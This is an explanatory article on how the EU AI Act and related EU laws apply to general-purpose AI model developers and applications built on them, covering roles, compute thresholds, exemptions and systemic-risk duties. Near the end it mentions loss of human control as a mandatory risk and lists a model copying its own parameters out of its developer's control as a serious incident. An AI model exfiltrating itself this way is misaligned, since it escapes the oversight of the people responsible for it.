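# How EU digital law applies to frontier AI developers and to applications built on their models

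## Which EU laws apply to AI models and applications?

European Union (EU) law applies to both general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models and the products companies build on them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks. A small number of developers, most of them outside Europe, make the most capable ones. The products are far more numerous and include chatbots, recruitment tools, coding assistants and software inside medical devices. The main statute is the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Companies also have to follow EU laws on online platforms, competition, personal data, copyright and product liability, and several of these often apply to the same product.

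### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of parameters, which are a very large set of numbers, and an architecture, which is the design by which a computer combines those numbers with an input to calculate an output. To make something that people can use, a company has to add at least an interface, and usually also filters, standing instructions and connections to search engines or databases. The AI Act calls the result an AI system, which in everyday language is an application. For example, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it was the system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, likewise treats a model as an essential component of a system but not a system on its own.

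The legal definitions are in *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The Act does not define AI models in general.

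That omission is common. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. They propose that the model consists of the parameters and architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system. No authority has to adopt this distinction, but it is a workable rule of thumb.

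Whether a legal remedy works can depend on whether it applies to the model or the application. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, objecting among other things to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that these restrictions applied to the service, while the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

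AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software, fit into the same scheme, although the Act does not mention them as a category. The European Commission treats an agent as typically an AI system with a general-purpose model inside, so the rules for both apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent built on someone else's model creates two regulated objects, which two different companies may be responsible for.

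### From the developer to the person affected

The Act assigns duties by role, and a recruitment tool can illustrate all of the roles. Suppose a developer in California trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it in the EU through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer is the model's *provider*, the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act applies to the developer even though it is based in California, because the model is on the EU market.

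A software company in Lyon then builds the model into a program that ranks job applications, which makes the company a *downstream provider*. It is also the provider of the finished AI system, which counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. If the company first retrains the model on old applications, it is also a *downstream modifier*, and it can take on some of the model developer's duties if the change is large enough.

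A supermarket chain in Poland buys the program and uses it to sort job applicants. The chain is the *deployer*, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who asks a chatbot for holiday tips at home is not a deployer. The Act calls each applicant an *affected person*. Applicants may never see the program and have probably never heard of the company in Lyon.

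One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is the provider of both its models and ChatGPT, and the definition of a downstream provider expressly includes a company that builds its own model into its own system. A law firm whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT is a deployer.

Splitting the duties makes sense because no single company in the chain has all the relevant information. The Californian developer knows what went into the training and how the model did in tests, but it may never learn that a supermarket is using the model to choose cashiers. The company in Lyon knows about that use but not about the training or the test results. The Act therefore obliges model providers to give downstream providers information that only the model providers have and that downstream providers need to meet their own obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose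 models, this covers the tasks the model is meant for, the technical requirements for building it into a product, and the type and origin of the training data.

### What triggers each law

**The AI Act** applies when someone places an AI model or system on the EU market or puts a system into use there. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) summarises the Act as regulating models according to their capabilities and systems according to their risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are the next tier, and the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed their rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Systems such as chatbots are in the tier below and must make clear that they are machines. Most applications fall into none of these groups. When the Commission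 drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

**The Digital Services Act (DSA)** applies to online services that connect people with content or with each other, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties start when a service has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it. The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or elections.

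**The Digital Markets Act (DMA)** applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission designates because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven as of April 2026: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Together they had 23 designated services, and the law's obligations are meant to give rivals and business customers a fair chance on those services.

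**Data protection law**, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies when an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A developer processes personal data when it trains a model on web pages that name people, as does a deployer that enters customer records into a chatbot.

**Copyright law** applies when someone copies protected works, which developers do when they gather books, articles and pictures for training. A 2019 EU directive permits copying for text and data mining, but commercial developers can rely on this exception only where the rightholders have not reserved their rights. The AI Act also requires model providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations.

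**Product liability law** lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive so that software counts as a product, and Nannini and colleagues include the directive among the laws that makers of AI agents must take into account.

Several of these laws can apply to the same product, as they do to ChatGPT. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR, consumer protection law, product safety law and the DSA's liability rules intact, according to the text as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A company can therefore meet every duty in the AI Act and still break the GDPR.

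| Law | What triggers it | Position of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A model or application on the EU market | Applies twice, since OpenAI provides both the model and the application |
| Digital Services Act | An online service with many users | Applies to the search function, with extra duties by January 2027 |
| Digital Markets Act | Control of a platform that businesses depend on | OpenAI was not among the gatekeepers in April 2026 |
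| GDPR | Personal data | Applies to users' conversations and to personal data in the training material |
| Copyright law | Protected works | Applies to works that OpenAI copies for training |
| Product liability law | Damage from a defective product | Can apply if a defect in ChatGPT harms someone |

The DSA entry is based on the Commission's designation of ChatGPT, announced on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it can search the web, and that its search function alone had 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold for designation.

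The DMA is the only one of the six laws that does not apply to ChatGPT, though it does apply to some other chatbots. In the questions and answers on its *DMA Review*, the European Commission treats AI that is an integral part of a designated service as already covered. Google Search is such a service, and the Commission has also designated it under the DSA, so a chatbot that Google builds into its search page can come under all six laws. The Commission is also considering whether to designate some AI services separately, as virtual assistants.

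Small companies also face overlapping laws, though usually fewer of them. Nannini and colleagues mapped common types of AI agent to the rules that apply to each. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds comes under the AI Act's transparency rules and the GDPR, and under the DSA if it runs on an online platform. If the same agent helps decide who gets credit or insurance, it can become a high-risk system under the AI Act. They argue that the rules depend on the field in which an agent operates, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its underlying technology, since most agents work in much the same way.

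### Who makes, enforces and interprets the rules

The AI Act, the DSA, the DMA and the GDPR are regulations, which bind companies directly and in the same words in all 27 member states. EU copyright and product liability law consist mainly of directives. A directive requires each member state to achieve a certain result through its own national law, so the details can vary between countries.

The Commission proposes EU laws and also enforces some of them. It alone enforces the DMA, and it supervises the largest services under the DSA. For general-purpose AI models it acts through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether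 products on sale follow the rules, deal with most AI applications. In *General-purpose AI models*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies that the AI Office supervises the models themselves. Separate national authorities enforce data protection law, and national courts hear most disputes over copyright and compensation.

Much of what developers consult from day to day is not binding law. The European Commission has published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose and who counts as their provider. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission acknowledges that these guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but it says it will base its own enforcement on them. A developer that reads the Act differently may be right, but may have to go to court to establish this.

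The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A developer that signs it can demonstrate compliance by carrying out its measures. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a product follows such a standard, the authorities must presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's researchers note that the code carries no such presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

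### How general-purpose models came into the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no chapter on these models. Like EU product safety law, it placed responsibility on the maker of the finished product. It graded AI systems by the use their makers intended, such as screening CVs or assessing credit. If the maker bought a component, such as a model, from another company, the two were to settle their cooperation by contract.

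To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both thought it required too little of the companies at the top of the supply chain, but they wanted different fixes. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch. That position would have created a category of "general purpose AI system", broad enough to include tools that only recognise speech or images. Providers of these systems would have had to meet requirements much like those for high-risk systems, unless they had in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses.

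The Parliament voted in June 2023, after half a year of public excitement about ChatGPT, and went further by proposing duties for developers of the underlying models. It called these "foundation models", a term researchers at Stanford University had introduced in 2021. Developers would have had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, secure their models against attack, save energy and register the models.

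Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The final Act regulates the model, as the Parliament had wanted, but calls it a "general-purpose AI model" and reserves the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The new chapter also keeps the framework of a product safety law, so a provider's duties depend on when it places a model on the market. That moment is harder to identify for a model that a company uses internally, offers over an API and keeps changing than for a physical product. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025.

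## When does a developer's model come under the AI Act?

The AI Act's duties for model developers apply to a company that is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has placed the model on the EU market. The Act defines these terms only broadly, so developers turn to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which add numerical tests and examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the tests allow exceptions.

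### Is it a general-purpose model?

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one general enough to do a wide range of tasks competently and to fit into many applications, however its developer distributes it. The definition gives as a typical case a model that learns from large amounts of data by "self-supervision", which means predicting parts of the data themselves, such as the next word in a text. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

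Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The Commission chose this criterion because it decided that these models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of tasks. It gives language special weight because a model that can produce language can also use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

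The number comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. It suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission therefore estimated how much computing went into eight widely used models of roughly that size. For most large language models, a good approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One model in the sample had 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens:

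6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Another had 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That puts it below the threshold, even though it has six times as many parameters as the smaller model, which is above it. The Commission measures compute because it reflects both a model's size and the amount of training data, but calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

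Developers can also work from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. One model in the sample took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that rate, a hundred such chips would reach 10^23 in a little over three weeks. The threshold is therefore low enough to include many companies that have never trained a frontier model. (The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher.)

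The Commission's draft guidelines suggested an even lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold because academic groups and non-profits had trained the models below 10^23 FLOP in its earlier sample purely for research, which made those models a poor guide to what the Act should cover.

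A model can meet the criterion and still fall outside the definition. The table shows how the test applies to examples from the guidelines. Its last row follows from the Commission's general rule on exceptions.

| Model | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Very likely |
| Only transcribes speech, 10^24 FLOP | Yes, because it generates text | No, its task is too narrow |
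| Only composes music from text prompts, 10^24 FLOP | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, its task is too narrow |
| Only plays chess or models the weather, 10^24 FLOP | No, it generates none of the listed kinds of output | No |
| Generates text but does few tasks well, 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Generates text and does many tasks well, under 10^23 FLOP | No | Yes, as an exception |

The case in the last row may become more common. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, more models below the threshold will meet the legal definition, and their makers may not realise it. The Commission says it may change its approach as the technology develops, and may use benchmarks (standard tests of ability) to classify models.

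The European Commission does not seem to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) so far. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but nobody else appears to have reported a new version. That date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the publication date on the Commission's download page.

### Who is the provider?

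For general-purpose models, the Act regulates only providers, whereas for AI systems it also gives duties to deployers, importers and distributors. According to the European Commission's answers to questions from companies, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already available in the EU is not the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

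The provider can be a company, a public authority or an individual. The definition also covers anyone who has a model developed by someone else and offers it under their own name. If a bank pays a contractor to train a model and then offers it to the public under the bank's name, the bank is the provider rather than the contractor. Contracts can help show who was in charge, but the Commission says it will decide unclear cases individually.

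The same approach determines who is responsible for a model on a public repository, a website where developers share models for download. The European Commission considers the developer that uploaded the model to be its provider, even though another company hosts the files. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the project, but it can be the whole consortium.

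### Has the model reached the EU market?

Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission, a developer can do this by:

- giving customers access through an API or a cloud service
- offering the model for download from a public repository or software library
- delivering a physical copy, or installing the model on a customer's own computers
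- building the model into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app

A developer that offers only a chatbot or an app has still placed its model on the market, even if it never gives anyone else the model, because a recital treats a provider that builds its own model into its own product as having supplied both. The rules for models then apply alongside any rules for the application, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. Some uses of a model inside a company also count as placing it on the market, even if no customer has access to it.

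It is less clear when the Act covers models offered as free downloads. The European Commission says that an open-source release can place a model on the market, since commercial supply can be free of charge. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other services seems to be supplying it commercially. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research.

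The date a model was first supplied in the EU also determines when the duties begin to apply. If it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models the duties apply from the start. The Commission counts versions as one model if the provider derives them from the same large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. A developer can therefore improve an old model, release it under a new name and still have until August 2027. The Commission acknowledges that a "release" happening now may fall within this transition period, and that unpublished technical details may be needed to establish whether it does. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell from a launch date whether the duties apply yet.

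### Why the developer's location does not matter

Article 2 of the Act applies the rules to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A law limited to European companies would have left out most frontier developers and put their European competitors at a disadvantage.

Providers based outside the EU are harder to supervise, so *Article 54* of the Act requires them to have a contact inside it. Before they place a model on the market, they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. Friedl (2025) describes such representatives as a cornerstone of EU digital and product safety law. The GDPR, the DSA and the rules on medical devices also require some foreign companies to have one.

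The representative has to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the mandate must also allow the authorities to deal with the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The developer remains the provider and keeps its legal duties even when it appoints a representative.

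Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) says the AI Office now expects developers to have made these appointments. Mätzler founded a firm that acts as a representative and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Act clearly imposes the duty. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

### A model that arrives inside another company's product

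A model can also reach the EU without its developer selling anything there. Suppose a developer in Seoul licenses a model to a software company in Toronto, which builds it into a customer service application and sells the application in Spain. In the European Commission's view, the model enters the EU market when the application does, and the developer in Seoul is the model's provider. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

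The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distributing and using the model in the EU, including integrating it into applications meant for the EU. A contract that doesn't mention the EU would not be enough. A clause would probably also fail if it stopped the Toronto company from reselling the model itself in Europe but let it sell products containing the model there. If the exclusion is valid and the Toronto company sells its application in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the application.

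The company would then owe the authorities documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, and would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen. When a company becomes a provider by retraining a model, the Commission limits its duties to the changes it made, but the guidelines set no such limit for a company that ignores an exclusion. In practice, the company would need the developer's help or would have to use a different model.

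An exclusion does not help a developer that supplies the model in the EU directly. If the Seoul company also licensed the model to a customer in Madrid, or opened a chatbot to users there, it would itself have placed the model on the market. The guidelines do not address a developer that puts an exclusion in its contracts and then does nothing about obvious sales in Europe.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge. The Act defines placing on the market as first making *the model* available in the EU, and the developer in Seoul could argue that it supplied the model only in Canada. The Commission can reply that, according to a recital, the rules for models also apply when a model forms part of a system, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

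### American and Chinese developers

Large American developers clearly come under the Act, since they offer chatbots and APIs directly to people and companies in the EU. The Commission began to use its new powers in August 2026, when it required leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The Commission did not name them, but by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

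However, a company is a provider only for the models it has placed on the market, and it can keep a particular model out of the EU. The public does not always know which models are available there. Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) notes that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the developers' models were available in the EU.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that offers such a model for download in the EU as part of its business places it on the market, just as an American company does by selling API access. European companies use these models. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal, and that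 the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. In the Siemens example, Alibaba remains the provider of Qwen, and Siemens is the provider of the software.

Huxiu also says, incorrectly, that frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet the full duties for systemic risk. The Act has no such rule, and its presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute. Chinese model makers have not signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, as Huxiu correctly reports, but this does not affect whether the rules for models apply to them.

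The Commission has less practical power over open-weight developers. If a Chinese developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, it needs no representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to contact. Companies that have downloaded a model can also keep running their copies whatever the developer does, whereas a developer that sells API access can shut the model off for European customers.

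The transition period delays the duties for some of the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny soon afterwards, including from data protection authorities. The AI Act's duties for models had not yet begun. If R1 was on the EU market before they did, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet them.

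## What must the developer of a general-purpose model do?

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also look for ways it could cause large-scale harm, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

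| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission about the model | No | No | Yes |
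| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Documentation for the authorities and for customers

*Article 53* of the Act requires providers to keep two sets of documents. The set for the authorities describes the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, the data, computing power and energy used, and the evaluation results. The provider must keep these documents up to date but hands them over only if the AI Office asks. A national authority that needs them for its own supervision can ask the AI Office to request them.

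The European Commission expects developers to offer a different set of information, without being asked, to downstream providers, the companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It covers the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, the tools and infrastructure a customer needs, and how the developer selected and prepared the training data.

The Act requires evaluation results only in the documents for the authorities, not in those for customers. A company that builds a recruitment tool would probably want the underlying model's bias test results. It can argue that it needs them because the documents for customers must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations. The developer can reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. The Act does not settle how much detail a customer can insist on.

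The public sees only the training-data summary, not either set of documents. The developer must keep separate documents for each model for as long as the model exists. The Commission treats all versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so the developer updates the same documents with every new version. The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice includes a standard form for this.

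### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documents or appoint an EU representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a model whose parameters, architecture and instructions are public, but these reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

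Many models that their makers call open do not qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a company to seek further permission once it exceeds a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3 set such a threshold at 700 million monthly users, so it would not qualify on the Commission's reading. A developer may require users to credit it and to share modified versions under the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

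The developer must not make money from access to the model either. The Commission's examples of doing so include:

- a double licence, free for academics but not for businesses
- a support contract that users have to buy before they can get the model
- hosting the model only on the developer's own website, where visitors pay or see advertisements
- collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless this serves only to keep the model secure

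Paid hosting therefore seems compatible with the exemption if people can download the model for free. Developers can also sell optional support or a premium version with extra features.

### How people on Hugging Face respond to the Act

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, is a natural place to look for developers who rely on the exemption. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the site's public material up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They obtained about 4.2 million cards (the description pages of models, datasets and demonstration apps), about a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on changes. They searched this material for the Act's name, number and abbreviation, and two people independently classified all 3,332 matches. More than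 half were irrelevant, often because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or about who was responsible for it, typically a sentence or a paragraph that did not explain how the owner had complied. Nine claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. One owner argued that the model had used less than 10^23 FLOP, mistaking the Commission's non-binding criterion for a rule in the Act. Fifteen discussions alleged violations, ten of them started by one user. There were a few signs that the Act had practical effects. For example, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion wrote that they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

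The study measures how often people mention the Act, which is a poor measure of compliance. More than half of the cards describe datasets or apps, and many of the models are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. A developer can also publish an adequate training-data summary without naming the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many people who upload models are relying on the open-source exemption, perhaps mistakenly. They cite earlier research which found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model with no licence at all cannot qualify for the exemption, even if anyone can download it.

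### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that could spread through products built on the model. Directly measuring whether a model matches the most advanced ones is hard, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

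The main training run is only part of that total. The Commission wants developers to count all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. They must also count the computing used to generate artificial training data that is not public, even if they discard most of those data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this takes:

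6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just below the threshold. The developer then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, keeps the best tenth and trains the model on it. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the generation adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra training adds 0.6 × 10^24. This brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies.

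Computing used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count toward the threshold. Neither does computing used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller model learns, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability with far less computing, so a developer could use well over 10^25 FLOP to train a parent that it never releases and then sell a capable smaller model that stays below the threshold.

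A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total amount of computing before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model is finished. A developer with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring the total, even after release. The notification states the amount of computing to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. An error of up to 30% is acceptable.

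### Contesting the classification

*Article 52*, also in the Commission's edition, allows a provider to argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise, so a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could be well behind the frontier. The provider must supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

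The duties continue to apply during this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

A developer cannot get its model out of the upper tier by pointing to safeguards. For example, a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might say that it has trained the model to refuse such requests and will offer it only through a closely monitored API. In the Commission's view, the model still poses a systemic risk, which the developer is managing. This makes sense because safeguards can fail. If promising them were enough to leave the upper tier, the developer would no longer have a duty under the Act to test whether they worked. It can, however, count the same safeguards towards its duty to reduce risks.

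The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII to the Act, include test results, the number of users, how easily the model's use could grow and the tools it can operate, according to the European Commission. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

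### From four duties to a safety framework

*Article 55* of the Act, in the edition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is unacceptable.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out much of the procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains ten commitments. When it came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

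A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its most advanced models. The framework has to describe the company's risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. For example, one tier might be the ability to give a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen, and a higher tier might be the ability to help an expert design a new one. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

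The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. Since the company can notify the Commission before training begins, the framework may be due while the model is still being trained. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the framework is inadequate. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that developers can copy.

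Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Every signatory has to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company adds any others that it finds and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
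2. It analyses each risk, using research literature, records of past incidents, forecasts and tests of the model itself. Article 55 requires some of these tests to be adversarial, which means that testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
3. It compares the results with its risk tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

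The company repeats the assessment when later events undermine its conclusions. Between assessments, it runs lighter tests, many of them automated, at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more people access.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. This is the main difference from medicines, which need a regulator's permission first.

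Signatories therefore keep much discretion, since they draw up their own tiers and judge their own models against them. The main constraint is that the framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so a company with much weaker methods than its competitors would struggle to defend them. The AI Office can make that comparison because it sees all signatories' frameworks.

In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report explaining the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. A signatory has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking that it is effective. The report includes a checklist for assigning them.

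### Incidents and cybersecurity

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office applies the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, which covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Office also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

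The Code defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give customers and users a way to report them. Samwald and colleagues point out that the relevant records are often scattered and that companies may overwrite them, so tracking must be in place before an incident occurs. They also specify that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

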